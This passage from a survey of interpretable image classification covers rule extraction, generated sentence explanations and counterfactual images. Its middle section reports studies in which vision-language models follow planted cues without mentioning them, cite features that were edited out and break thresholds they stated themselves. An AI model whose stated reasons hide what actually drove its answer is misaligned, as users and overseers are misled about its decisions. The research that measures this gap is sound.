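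They also retrained the network with Elite BackProp, a method that makes each class rely on a few strongly responding filters. Averaged over seven tasks, this cut the number of conditions from 120 to 36 and raised accuracy from 75% to 78%. Much of the accuracy gain came from the traffic signs, where results varied widely between training runs.

### Replacing the classifier head or imitating it

NeSyFOLD's rules can either replace the network's classifier head or explain it, and their faithfulness depends on which they do. If they replace the head, the rule that applied is the actual last step of the computation. If the old head stays in use and the rules only explain it, they are an approximation. With ten kinds of room to classify, in more than half of all cases they would explain a label that the network didn't give.

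High fidelity doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, because it measures only how often the rules and the network assign the same label. Suppose a network recognises pelicans by the water behind them and a rule set recognises them by the beak. If every pelican in the test set sits on water, the network and the rules will agree on every pelican, although the rules give the wrong reason for the network's choice.

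*Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (Padalkar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up experiment that tried to avoid losing accuracy to thresholding by preparing the filters for it during training. The method assigns a few filters to each class and adds a loss term that pushes their outputs towards 1 for images of that class and the outputs of all other filters towards 0. In the best version, which picks the filters at random, the rules averaged 87% accuracy with 17 conditions, and the network averaged 90%. The gap was larger on the harder room-classification tasks, at 75% against 85% for five kinds of room and 61% against 69% for ten.

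Another version omitted the ordinary classification loss, so the network's head never learned to classify and reached only 26% accuracy. The rules, which determined all of the combined system's labels, were 79% accurate. They agreed with the head on only 24% of images, so they were useless as a description of it.

The new loss trains certain filters to respond whenever the image belongs to a certain class, so they become class detectors. Accuracy and rule length don't measure this drawback. The rule "bathroom, if filter 145 is on" is short because the network has done most of the classifying before the rules are applied. To learn more, the reader needs a heatmap. In the examples Padalkar and colleagues show, the bathroom filter responds to toilets and sinks, and the bedroom filter to beds.

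### NeSyViT and a rule set for three rooms

Vision transformers have no filters that each scan the image for one pattern, so *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) presents NeSyViT, which adds a sparse concept layer to supply the predicates. This layer replaces the head of a ViT-Base and computes 128 values between 0 and 1 from the final classification token.

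Padalkar and Gupta train the model with three loss terms. A contrastive loss makes the 128 values similar for images of the same class and different for images of different classes. An entropy loss penalises values far from both 0 and 1, so a value of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss but 0.99 adds only 0.06. A sparsity loss keeps most values near 0. After training, they round the values to 0 or 1 and pass them to FOLD-SE-M.

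For bedrooms, bathrooms and kitchens, this produced just three rules, here with the names that the automatic labelling gave the units:

1. Bedroom, if "bed" is on.
2. Bathroom, if "water cooler, tray, refrigerator, range" is off.
3. Kitchen, if "refrigerator" is on.

Suppose a photograph of a bathroom gives these three units the values 0.03, 0.06 and 0.02, which all round to 0. Rule 1 fails because the "bed" unit is off. Rule 2 applies because the unit for kitchen equipment is off, so the label is "bathroom" and the system never reaches rule 3. A photograph of a kitchen might give the values 0.02, 0.96 and 0.91, which round to 0, 1 and 1. Rules 1 and 2 fail, and rule 3 gives "kitchen".

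The second rule depends on its place in the list, which makes its full condition "no bed and no kitchen equipment". No rule checks for a bathtub or a toilet, so a photograph of an empty street would probably be classified as a bathroom too. Because of rounding, a small change in a value can also change the classification. If the value for "bed" fell from 0.51 to 0.49 while the other two units stayed off, a bedroom would be classified as a bathroom.

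| Task | Ordinary ViT accuracy (%) | NeSyViT accuracy (%) | Rules | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 99 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 kinds of room | 98 | 99 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 kinds of room | 90 | 98 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 kinds of room | 76 | 94 | 10 | 14 |
| 43 traffic signs | 99 | 98 | 43 | 51 |

NeSyViT was on average 5.1 points more accurate than the ordinary transformer over seven tasks. The rules probably didn't cause this gain, since rounding only removes information. The new losses are the more likely cause, but Padalkar and Gupta don't report how well an ordinary classifier would do on the same 128 values. They also don't report fidelity, which is reasonable because the rules are the model's only classifier, so there are no other predictions for them to match.

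The number of rules grows with the number of classes, at about one rule and little more than one condition per class. These rules are easy to read, but they suggest that NeSyViT's units, too, are mostly class detectors.

### ProtoTree: a path of present and absent parts

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020) introduced ProtoTree. Each branching point in its decision tree holds one prototype, and an image takes one branch if any of its patches resembles the prototype closely enough and the other if not. During training, the image follows both branches, weighted by the similarity, so that gradient descent can adjust the prototypes. At test time, it can follow a single path, which forms an if-then rule such as "if the bird has a red head and no striped wing, it is species A".

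A tree scales well with the number of classes because each answer can rule out many of them at once. Seven yes-or-no questions can separate at most 128 species and eight can separate 256, so a well-balanced tree for the 200 species of CUB-200 needs paths of about eight conditions. ProtoTree uses about a tenth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet and is more accurate on CUB-200. An ensemble of five trees comes close to the accuracy of the best uninterpretable models, but a reader has to follow five paths. ProtoTree is trained directly as a classifier, so there is no original network against which to measure its fidelity.

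When a tree classifies by following a single path, one wrong branch can decide the outcome. ProtoPNet adds up its matches, so a strong match for the wing can make up for a poor match for the head, but a tree that has taken the wrong branch may never test the wing. This could explain why ProtoTree lost more accuracy than the other models when Sacha and colleagues altered the pixels outside the highlighted boxes, although its prototype scores fell far less than ProtoPNet's. ProtoTree's boxes also often miss the evidence, so a reader may misidentify the part that decided a branch.

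Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025), in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, put a different kind of tree on top of convolutional layers. Each branching point compares a weighted sum of a few features with a threshold, so the tree uses the features' strengths without rounding them first. However, a condition such as "0.7 times feature 12 minus 0.4 times feature 80 exceeds 0.2" is harder to put into words.

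### Anchors: a rule for one prediction

Anchors leaves the classifier unchanged and looks for a rule that explains a single prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who also developed LIME, proposed it in 2018. For a photograph, each predicate states that a particular superpixel, or patch of the image, is visible. An anchor is a set of superpixels that nearly always keeps the prediction the same, whatever replaces the rest of the picture.

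Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ the image and $z$ a randomly altered version of it. The two measures of an anchor $A$ are

$$\mathrm{precision}(A) = P\big(f(z)=f(x)\mid A \text{ holds for } z\big), \qquad \mathrm{coverage}(A) = P\big(A \text{ holds for } z\big).$$

Suppose the anchor for a pelican consists of three superpixels that show its beak. If the classifier predicts "pelican" for 960 of 1,000 altered images in which those three remain visible, the estimated precision is 96%. If the random alterations keep each superpixel with probability 0.5, the coverage is $0.5^3$, or 12.5%. Adding two superpixels may raise the precision but cuts the coverage to about 3%. The search adds conditions until the precision passes a chosen threshold, such as 95%, and selects the candidate with the highest coverage.

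Precision is a local counterpart of fidelity, since it measures how often the rule predicts the unchanged model's output. As in any deletion test, the result depends on how the method replaces the hidden parts. Coverage is less useful for images than for tabular data. A rule such as "age above 50" applies to many people, but a superpixel belongs to one photograph, so the coverage of an image anchor doesn't measure how many other photographs the explanation fits.

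Anchors produces no general rule set, so it has no accuracy or rule count to compare with NeSyFOLD's. Its rules don't have to become longer as the number of classes grows, because each one only has to preserve a single prediction.

### Rules over hidden features

*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extracts predicates to explain trained networks with many more classes, the 1,000 of ImageNet. It sorts the features of the last layer by their contribution to the predicted class, then adds them one at a time to the logits of all classes until the predicted class has the highest logit. The median number of features needed was one for a ResNet-50, three for a ViT-Base, four for ConvNeXt and seven for Swin.

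These short lists always reproduce the label, because the procedure adds features until they do, but they can include a feature that favoured another class. Suppose three features contribute 3, 2 and 1 to class A, and 4, 0 and 0 to class B. Class A wins by 6 to 4. After the first feature, B leads by 4 to 3, and after the second, A leads by 5 to 4, so the explanation consists of the first two features. It includes the first even though that feature helped B more than A and the second alone would have been enough.

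VisionLogic turns a selected feature into a predicate by setting a threshold for each class at the feature's weakest response among the source images for which the procedure selected it. On new images, 97 to 99% of the selected features that had a threshold for that class also met it. But a predicate can be true without being part of the explanation. One predicate in the ViT-Base was true for 78% of a class's images, while the procedure selected its feature for only 10%.

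*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) imitates a network with a full set of rules. It first selects the neurons that best separate each class from the others. If a neuron exceeds its threshold for 90% of the images in a class and stays below it for 80% of all other inputs, its score is $0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7$ out of 2. A decision tree then condenses the on-off patterns of the best neurons into a short rule set.

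On four small benchmarks that don't involve photographs, NeuroLogic's rules were compact, averaging between four and 11 clauses, with a fidelity of 90 to 93% and an accuracy of 85 to 93%. On one of these benchmarks, an older method needed 392 clauses for the same accuracy. These results don't show that the approach would work as well for a large image classifier.

### Fuzzy rules over foundation-model features

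Fuzzy rules avoid the sharp threshold by letting a condition be partly true. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (Vasilakakis and Iakovidis, 2026) applies them to images of the digestive tract. The method leaves a pretrained vision transformer unchanged, clusters its patch tokens into prototypes of normal and abnormal tissue, and describes each patch's similarity to a prototype as low, medium or high. If these terms are centred on 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a similarity of 0.7 counts as two-thirds high and one-third medium.

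Each prototype's contribution is the similarity multiplied by the degree of its best-fitting term, here $0.7 \times 0.67 = 0.47$. The method assigns each patch to the class with the higher average contribution, then classifies the image by a vote over its patches. With a transformer pretrained on endoscopy images, it came within a few AUROC points of classifiers trained on the same features.

With this formula, however, a patch that resembles a prototype more closely can provide less evidence for the prototype's class. In this example, a similarity of exactly 0.5 counts as fully medium and contributes 0.5, while a similarity of 0.65 lies halfway between two terms and contributes only about 0.33.

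Vasilakakis and Iakovidis also shorten the displayed rules to keep them readable, retaining only the leading conditions for each class, sometimes just one, such as "Abnormal: High". The classifier decides by comparing averages over all prototypes, so the displayed rule only summarises the decision.

### Rules written by a language model

*Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) builds rules from words instead of hidden features. A vision-language model lists what is visible in some training images of each class, and a language model combines these observations into rules. Using the images helps prevent conditions that no picture could satisfy. An earlier system that did not use them had proposed "presence of allergic response" as a sign of a basophil, a type of white blood cell. Sinha and colleagues report that their approach reduces such invented conditions by up to half and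 improves on earlier rule-based systems by an average of 5%.

At test time, a vision-language model scores how clearly each condition holds. A rule's score is the lowest of its conditions' scores, so conditions scoring 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3 give the rule 0.3. Each class takes the score of its highest-scoring rule. The system then averages each class's rule score with the score from an ordinary model that doesn't explain its predictions. For example, suppose the ordinary model gives basophil 0.48 and another cell type 0.52, while their best rules score 0.95 and 0.40. With equal weights, basophil gets 0.715 and the other cell type 0.46, so the rules change the label to basophil.

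The rules here supply only one of the two terms used to choose the label, so they neither replace the classifier head nor imitate it. When both terms favour the same class, the displayed rule may have made no difference to the label.

### When a predicate's name is wrong

A rule can mislead even when it is exactly what the system computed, because the computation uses the predicate's value and not its name. Concept bottleneck models have the same problem with their concept scores. In NeSyFOLD, the name comes from the ten images with the strongest response, but the predicate is true for every image above the threshold. For the filter with a mean of 10 and a threshold of 8.8, even an image with an average response makes the predicate true. So a predicate named "bathtub" may be true for many images that look nothing like those ten.

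Padalkar and colleagues checked the names by hand on correctly classified images. They counted a success if at least one object in the label was visible in the area the filter highlighted. As expected, the success rate rose when they allowed longer labels, since a label with more objects has more chances to be right. Names were less reliable in NeSyViT. In the three-room example, the "bed" unit responded consistently to beds, but the other two units responded to mixtures of features, and Padalkar and Gupta warn that such labels can mislead.

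A language model can make the names more fluent without making them more accurate. Gao, Soldà and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks*, learn rules about relations between objects in a picture, with placeholders for relations that don't have names yet. A multimodal language model then names each placeholder. A wrong name wouldn't change how the rules classify images, so measuring their accuracy wouldn't expose the mistake.

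VisionLogic tests the link to the image more directly by blurring a candidate region and accepting it only if the predicate switches off, enlarging the region if necessary. This is better evidence than a heatmap alone, although blurring can also switch a predicate off by making the image look unnatural. Geng and colleagues then highlight the foreground object inside the accepted region but don't repeat the test on the object alone. If the region contains a pelican and some water, the test doesn't show which of them the predicate depends on.

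## Explanations written as sentences

Concept models and rule sets use words to name quantities that determine the label, even when a language model supplies the words. Other systems explain a label with a sentence, such as "This is a western grebe because it has a long white neck and a red eye". These sentences are easy to read, but in the earliest systems they play no part in choosing the label.

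### A captioning network that receives the label

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, added a recurrent network to a bird classifier that reaches 84% accuracy on CUB-200. The network generates a sentence one word at a time and keeps a memory of the words so far. At each step, it uses this memory, the classifier's features for the photograph and a vector representing the predicted species to compute a probability for every possible next word. It then selects a word at random according to those probabilities, and stops when it selects an end marker.

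The training data were five human descriptions of each photograph. The first loss term, the relevance loss, is low when the network gives a high probability to the words that people wrote. For a description with words $w_1,\dots,w_T$ of image $I$ and class $C$, it is

$$L_R = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}, I, C).$$

If the network assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 to the three words of a short description, the product of the probabilities is 0.1 and the loss is $-\log 0.1 = 2.3$.

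"This is a white bird with grey wings" can have a low loss even though it fits many species. The second term therefore rewards sentences that identify the species. The reward for a generated sentence $\tilde w$ is the probability that a separate classifier assigns to the correct species $C$ from the sentence alone, $R(\tilde w) = p(C \mid \tilde w)$. On new human descriptions, this classifier was correct 22% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Training minimises $L_R - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[R(\tilde w)]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the sentences the network might generate and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the reward.

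The reward applies only to a finished sentence. "Black" and "red eye" each fit many species, but an all-black bird with a bright red eye is probably a bronzed cowbird. This causes a problem for ordinary training, which follows the effect of a tiny change in each weight through to the loss. Such a change shifts the word probabilities slightly, but the word picked either stays the same or jumps to a different one, so there is no gradient to follow. Hendricks and colleagues solve this with REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning. The average reward is the sum of $p(\tilde w)R(\tilde w)$ over all sentences, and $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, so

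$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R(\tilde w)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tilde w)\,\nabla \log p(\tilde w)\big].$$

In practice, the network writes a sentence, and training raises that sentence's log-probability in proportion to its reward. Suppose the network is equally likely to write "a black bird", with a reward of 0.1, and "a black bird with a red eye", with a reward of 0.6. Training pushes up the probability of both, but pushes six times as strongly on the second. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the second sentence becomes more likely and the first less likely.

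The researchers compared the full model with four reduced versions. CIDEr measures how many word sequences a sentence shares with human descriptions of the same photograph, giving more weight to rare sequences. For the class rank, they compared each sentence with the human descriptions of all 200 species and recorded where the correct species ranked. Two experienced bird watchers also ranked the five models' explanations for 91 photographs. Lower ranks are better.

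| Inputs | Reward for naming the species | CIDEr | Class rank (1–200) | Expert rank (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | no | 43.8 | 15.8 | 2.92 |
| Image only | no | 42.0 | 24.4 | 3.11 |
| Image and label | no | 44.7 | 17.7 | 2.97 |
| Image only | yes | 51.9 | 19.8 | 3.22 |
| Image and label | yes | 56.7 | 13.1 | 2.78 |

The full model came first on every measure, and the reward clearly improved the match with human descriptions. The experts' preference for the full model was weak, since its average rank was close to 3, which is what a random order would give every model. Their second choice was the model that was not given the photograph and wrote the same sentence for every bird of a species.

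### Features that the photograph doesn't show

The label helps the network write specific sentences, but it also lets the network include typical features whether or not they appear in the image. Many downy woodpeckers have a red spot on the head, so a network that has learned this can mention the spot even when the pictured bird has none. Hendricks and colleagues showed the label's influence by feeding in wrong labels. With the label "painted bunting", a very colourful species, the network named colours that were absent from photographs of a cliff swallow and a Baltimore oriole.

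Two years later, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, added a check against the image. Their system works in four steps:

1. The 2016 model writes 100 candidate sentences for a photograph.
2. A simple grammar rule extracts phrases such as "red beak" and "black face".
3. A grounding model, which other image data had trained to find objects from descriptions, draws a box for each phrase and scores the match.
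4. A network called the phrase-critic combines the phrases, boxes and match scores into one score for the sentence.

The system discards candidates that the 2016 model considers too improbable, which removes ungrammatical ones, and shows the remaining sentence with the highest score.

The phrase-critic doesn't simply average the match scores, because they aren't comparable across body parts. A correctly located "yellow belly" may score much lower than a correctly located "yellow eye", because a belly has less definite edges. The phrase-critic learns to allow for this by comparing a human description of a photograph with a copy in which details have been changed, such as "red head" to "black head". If the description scores $S^p$ and the copy scores $S^n$, the loss is $\max(0,\ S^n - S^p + 1)$. Scores of 2 for the description and 1.5 for the copy give a loss of 0.5, and the loss is zero when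 the description scores at least 1 higher than the copy.

Annotators then checked the chosen sentences for 2,000 test photographs. Every phrase was correct in 62.0% of the phrase-critic's sentences, compared with 52.1% when the system chose by fluency alone and 49.9% when it averaged the match scores. (The paper's running text gives slightly lower figures, 59.7%, 51.5% and 47.7%.) The share of correct phrases rose only from 76.6% to 78.0%, so part of the gain could come from choosing sentences with fewer phrases. More than a third of the sentences still contained a mistake; for example, the system described a bird holding a red fruit as having a red beak.

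The phrase-critic can also explain why a bird isn't another species. It takes features of a similar species, finds the one that fits the photograph worst, and negates it. For example, it explained that a crested auklet isn't a red-faced cormorant because it doesn't have a long flat bill.

### True of the image, the class or the decision

Suppose that a classifier labels a photograph "pelican" because of the water behind the bird, and that the bird's throat pouch is out of sight. Three sentences about it could be true in different ways:

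| Sentence | True of the image | True of the class | True of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It has a long orange beak" | yes | yes | no |
| "It has a large throat pouch" | no | yes | no |
| "There is water behind it" | yes | no | yes |

Only the last column concerns faithfulness. CIDEr and the annotators' checks measure the property in the first column, and the class rank measures the one in the second. The bird watchers judged how well a sentence justified the species, which combines both properties. A classifier's reliance on water would not directly affect any of these scores.

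Training also doesn't tie the sentence to the features the classifier relied on. Two classifiers could share a backbone but have different heads, one relying on features of the beak and the other on features of the water. If both predict "pelican", the sentence network receives the same features and label from each, so it gives every sentence the same probability in both cases. A sentence about the beak would be faithful to only the first classifier. The phrase-critic doesn't help, because it checks whether the beak is in the picture without using the classifier.

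*CAuSE* (2025) tries to tie the sentence more closely to the decision by starting the sentence generator from the classifier's hidden state. It did better than prompted and fine-tuned vision-language models on all the measures in its comparison. But access to the hidden state isn't enough, since the 2016 bird model also received the classifier's features. Training must also reward the generator for reporting how the classifier uses those features.

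The terminology can obscure the distinction. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, in *Journey Before Destination*, use "visual faithfulness" for whether the statements in a model's reasoning match the image, which is truth of the image in the table's terms. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) points out that the usual quality scores for written explanations don't measure even this, because researchers developed them for text and they don't use the image.

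### Models that write both the label and the reasons

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words, so one network produces both the label and the explanation. It can write its reasons after the answer, as a justification, or before it, as a chain of thought. A chain of thought becomes part of the input from which the model computes the answer, so it could influence the answer, but the model can still use information it doesn't mention.

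Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) ran the test closest to ordinary classification in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They gave 12 models two tasks with known shortcuts. In Waterbirds, models must tell water birds from land birds, and the background usually matches the bird. In CelebA, they must decide whether a celebrity is blond, and blond hair is more common among the women in the dataset. A drop in accuracy on the unusual combinations suggests that the model used the shortcut. A second language model then read each chain of thought and judged whether it gave the shortcut as a reason.

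On Waterbirds, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 96% on images with matching backgrounds to 64% on the rest, and the model cited the background as a reason in 76% of cases. Across the 12 models, this rate ranged from 41% to 94%, so these explanations often revealed the kind of shortcut that the pelican classifier used. On CelebA, the rate was zero for 11 models and 1% for the other, although o4-mini's accuracy, for example, fell from 93% to 86%.

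Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue when relying on it seems reasonable, as with a lake behind a duck, and omit it otherwise. The explanations would then be least informative about the shortcuts a user most needs to know about. However, the CelebA result is less clear than the zeros suggest, because some accuracy gaps were only two or three points and one went the other way. Some models may have relied little on gender and so had little to report. The two groups also contain different photographs, which may differ in other ways.

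### Adding a misleading cue

Planting a cue avoids this problem because researchers can show the same picture with and without it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose a polygon's colour from several options. They added marks to the image that suggested a wrong option, with or without a written hint for the same option. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 scenes it had answered correctly without a cue.

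| Cue | Chose the endorsed wrong colour | Did so without mentioning any cue |
|---|---|---|
| Marks in the image | 44 (88%) | 40 (80%) |
| Marks and written hint | 49 (98%) | 6 (12%) |

With the marks alone, the model usually gave the wrong colour as if it had seen it. Adding the written hint made the explanations more open but the answers worse. The explanations were still incomplete. In 35 of the 49 wrong answers, the model mentioned the hint but not the marks, although the marks alone had misled it in 44 scenes. Asking the model for visual evidence and any cues didn't improve accuracy. On 40 scenes with both cues, this request reduced the number of wrong answers that mentioned neither cue from six to zero, but the model still followed the cues in 39.

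Newer models also followed the cues in small exploratory runs. GPT-6 Luna followed the cues on 19 of 22 questions about artistic style and visual similarity and never mentioned them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 polygon scenes and mentioned them every time. The tasks and procedures differed, so these numbers can't be used to rank the models.

### Editing the feature that the explanation cites

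Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, use the model's own explanation to choose which feature to test. In one example, a model identified a racket and cited its strings as the reason. The researchers used an image editor to replace the strings with a solid surface, then asked the model again. It gave the same answer and still cited the strings.

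The method resembles a deletion test, except that the edited picture is meant to look natural. An automatic check rejects edits that change too little of the target or too much of the rest. A language model then scores the new answer and the new explanation separately, giving each 1 if it fits the edited image and 0 if it doesn't, and multiplies the two scores. If both fit after a first edit but only the answer fits after a second, the products are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. The answer doesn't always have to change. A car without headlights is still recognisable by its tyres, so the answer can remain "car", but the explanation must no longer cite the headlights.

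Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.60 on 300 questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations, the highest of six models. The other five scored between 0.44 and 0.57. The automatic scoring seems sound, since it matched two human annotators in 83 of the 88 cases where they agreed with each other.

Ding and colleagues treat a failure as evidence of a gap and a pass only as the absence of a detected one. Even more caution seems warranted, because both points depend on whether the new output fits the edited picture. A model that described every picture correctly would get full marks, whatever had led to its first answer. A failure may also mean only that the model didn't notice the edit. The test is therefore better at detecting explanations that misdescribe the image than ones that describe the image correctly but give the wrong reason for the decision.

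### Rules that a model states and then breaks

In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) tested explanations in which a model predicts its own behaviour. They asked models how much of a line drawing must be red before the object counts as red, then showed them drawings with 0% to 100% of the area coloured. A model that gives a threshold of 50% should call an apple that is 30% red "white".

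GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases for objects with a typical colour. In one answer it gave a 50% threshold, noted that the apple was mostly white, and still answered "red". Misjudging the coloured area doesn't explain this, because its estimates were close to the true values. With similar amounts of colour, the five models broke their rules 5 to 32 percentage points more often for objects in their typical colours than for plain shapes, which suggests that knowledge of the object matters.

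According to the paper's title, people follow their rules, unlike the models. This is generous to the 173 participants, who followed their rules only about 30% of the time at the most difficult colour levels, measured by the thresholds they stated. The figure exceeds 80% only with thresholds that the researchers derived from the participants' answers, on the grounds that people overestimate coloured areas.

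*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) found a similar weakness when models described how they depended on the image or the text. In 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and condition, the models underestimated how much their answers would change when a missing input was restored.

### Changing the written reasons

If a chain of thought drives the answer, changing it should change the answer. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) applied this test to models whose reasoning mixes text with visual information. Altering the text changed the predictions significantly, but corrupting the visual part left them almost unchanged, so the visual steps contributed little even though they looked like evidence. For medicine, Basu (2026) proposes a similar test in *Position, Not Provenance*, which changes details in the model's own reasoning, such as left and right or the severity of a finding,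 and checks whether the answer changes to match.

Even when a model's answer follows altered reasoning text, it may not depend on the reasons in that text. Rahimiakbar and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 pictures with misleading cues, together with the reasoning it had written for the same pictures without cues. It answered 30 correctly. It got 38 right when given only its earlier answer, and one right when given the reasoning with the answer removed. The model was mostly copying the conclusion, although the reasoning without the answer contained little specific evidence it could have used instead.

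### Sentences that help without reporting the computation

A sentence may be useful even if it doesn't report what the network did. In their 2016 paper, Hendricks and colleagues distinguish introspection, which would explain the label "western grebe" by the high activation of some filter, from justification, which would point to the bird's red eyes. They chose justification because it may be more useful to people who don't know how vision systems work. The 2018 paper openly calls its sentences "rationalizations".

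This is a good defence if the user wants to learn about birds. A beginner needs a visible feature that distinguishes a grebe from an albatross, and it doesn't matter whether the network used the same one. Boxes around the named features also help. In Hendricks and colleagues' evaluation, annotators found explanations more informative with boxes in 41.9% of cases and equally informative with or without them in 49.3%. But someone deciding whether to use the pelican classifier on new photographs needs to know about the water, and a true sentence about the beak would give them false confidence. Wan and colleagues note that explanations can raise or lower trust. Neither bird paper measured whether the sentences led people to better decisions.

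Choosing sentences that fit the picture could even make errors harder to spot. When the label is wrong, the 2016 model may name features of the wrong species, and a careful reader can see that they are missing from the photograph. The phrase-critic picks the one of 100 candidate sentences that best matches the photograph, so it may find a convincing sentence for the wrong label. Displaying the critic's score might help readers notice the error, provided that even the best sentence for a wrong species scores low.

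## Explanations by generated counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is a version of the original picture, altered so that the classifier assigns it to a different class. If changing the water behind a pelican to grass changes the label to "goose", the water mattered to that prediction. Anyone can check this by running the classifier on the altered image, whereas a written explanation can name a feature that had no effect on the label. *FiRe* (2026), one of several recent methods for making such images, contrasts them with heatmaps, which mark regions but don't show what would have to change in them. For example, a heatmap can highlight a cat's eyes but can't show that larger pupils would move the prediction towards "dog".

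### Why gradient steps on pixels produce noise

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, describe the task as a search for the image $\tilde x$ that is closest to the original $x$, falls on the other side of the classifier's decision boundary and still looks like a real photograph. In practice, most methods minimise a sum of two losses,

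$$L(\tilde x) = -\lambda_c \log p(y\mid\tilde x) + \lambda_d\, d(x,\tilde x),$$

where $p(y\mid\tilde x)$ is the probability the classifier gives the target class $y$, $d$ is a distance between images, and $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_d$ are weights. Raising the target probability from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the negative logarithm from 2.3 to 0.1. With both weights at 1, the change is worth making only if it adds less than 2.2 to the distance.

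Minimising this loss by gradient descent on the pixels usually flips the label, but the change looks like faint noise. If the average absolute gradient of the target logit is 0.002, shifting each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 picture by 0.01 in whichever direction increases the logit raises it by $150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times 0.002 \approx 3.0$. The distance penalty doesn't prevent this, because the noisy picture is very close to the original.

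Such a picture is an adversarial example, and a person can't learn anything about beaks or water from it. One remedy is to explain only adversarially robust classifiers, which are trained to withstand such noise and have more meaningful gradients. But Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that these classifiers are less accurate than the ones people want to use. The other remedy is to have a generative model draw the altered image, which limits the search to realistic pictures.

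### StylEx: a generator trained with the classifier

*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) presents StylEx, a system built on a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator that produces images is trained against a discriminator that learns to tell them from real photographs. StylEx uses a GAN called StyleGAN2, which generates each image from numbers called style coordinates. A single coordinate often controls one visible property, such as pupil size.

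An ordinary GAN has no reason to reproduce the details that a particular classifier depends on. StylEx therefore includes the classifier $C$ in the training. An encoder turns a photograph $x$ into a vector, and the generator redraws the photograph as $x'$ from this vector and the classifier's output $C(x)$. Besides the usual GAN loss and a penalty for differences between $x$ and $x'$, training minimises

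$$L_{cls} = D_{KL}\big(C(x')\,\Vert\,C(x)\big),$$

which is zero when the classifier gives both pictures the same probabilities. If it gives "cat" 0.9 for the photograph and 0.6 for the redrawn version, with "dog" as the only alternative, the loss is $0.6\log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4\log(0.4/0.1) = 0.31$.

After training, a procedure called AttFind searches for the coordinates that matter to the classifier:

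1. It takes a set of images that the classifier doesn't assign to the target class, changes each style coordinate in both directions and records how much the target logit rises.
2. It selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average rise, ignoring coordinates that raise the logit in both directions.
3. It removes the images for which this change had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest.

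Suppose larger pupils raise the "dog" logit of three cat photographs by 3, 2.5 and 0.2, and drooping ears raise it by 0.5, 0.4 and 2.4. AttFind selects the pupils first because their average effect is 1.9, against 1.1 for the ears. If a rise above 1 counts as large, AttFind then removes the first two photographs and selects the ears for the third. To explain a single photograph, StylEx can show the coordinates with the largest effects one by one, or combine them until the label flips.

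Lang and colleagues measured how many of 1,000 images changed class when they altered up to ten coordinates, in percent:

| Classifier | GAN trained without the classifier | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7 | 83.2 |
| Perceived age | 93.0 | 93.9 |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7 | 25.0 |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9 | 66.7 |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2 | 91.2 |
| Retinal disease | 0.0 | 100 |

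Including the classifier made little difference for faces but a large difference for leaves and retinas, where the classes differ in small details. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that flipping the classification of 94% of those images required changing 40 coordinates.

People could also recognise the coordinates. Participants saw two examples of one coordinate's effect and picked which of two further animations showed the same effect. They chose correctly in 92 to 98% of cases, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In another task, everyone used the word "glasses" to describe the strongest coordinate for the classifier of perceived age. Wearing glasses doesn't make a person older, so the classifier probably learned this cue from its training photographs.

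### DiME: steering a diffusion model

Most later methods use diffusion models. These learn to remove noise from images a little at a time, so they can turn pure noise into a picture. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiME, which alters an image in four steps:

1. It adds noise to the photograph up to step 60 of 200, which destroys fine detail but keeps the coarse structure.
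2. It runs the diffusion model from the current noisy image to the end, to get a clean picture that the classifier can handle.
3. It computes the gradient of the loss on this clean picture and uses it to shift the next small denoising step. It then returns to step 2, until no noise is left.
4. If the label hasn't flipped, it starts again with more weight on the classification loss.

In symbols, the shifted denoising step draws the next image from

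$$z_{t-1} \sim \mathcal N\big(\mu(z_t) - \Sigma(z_t)\nabla L,\ \Sigma(z_t)\big),$$

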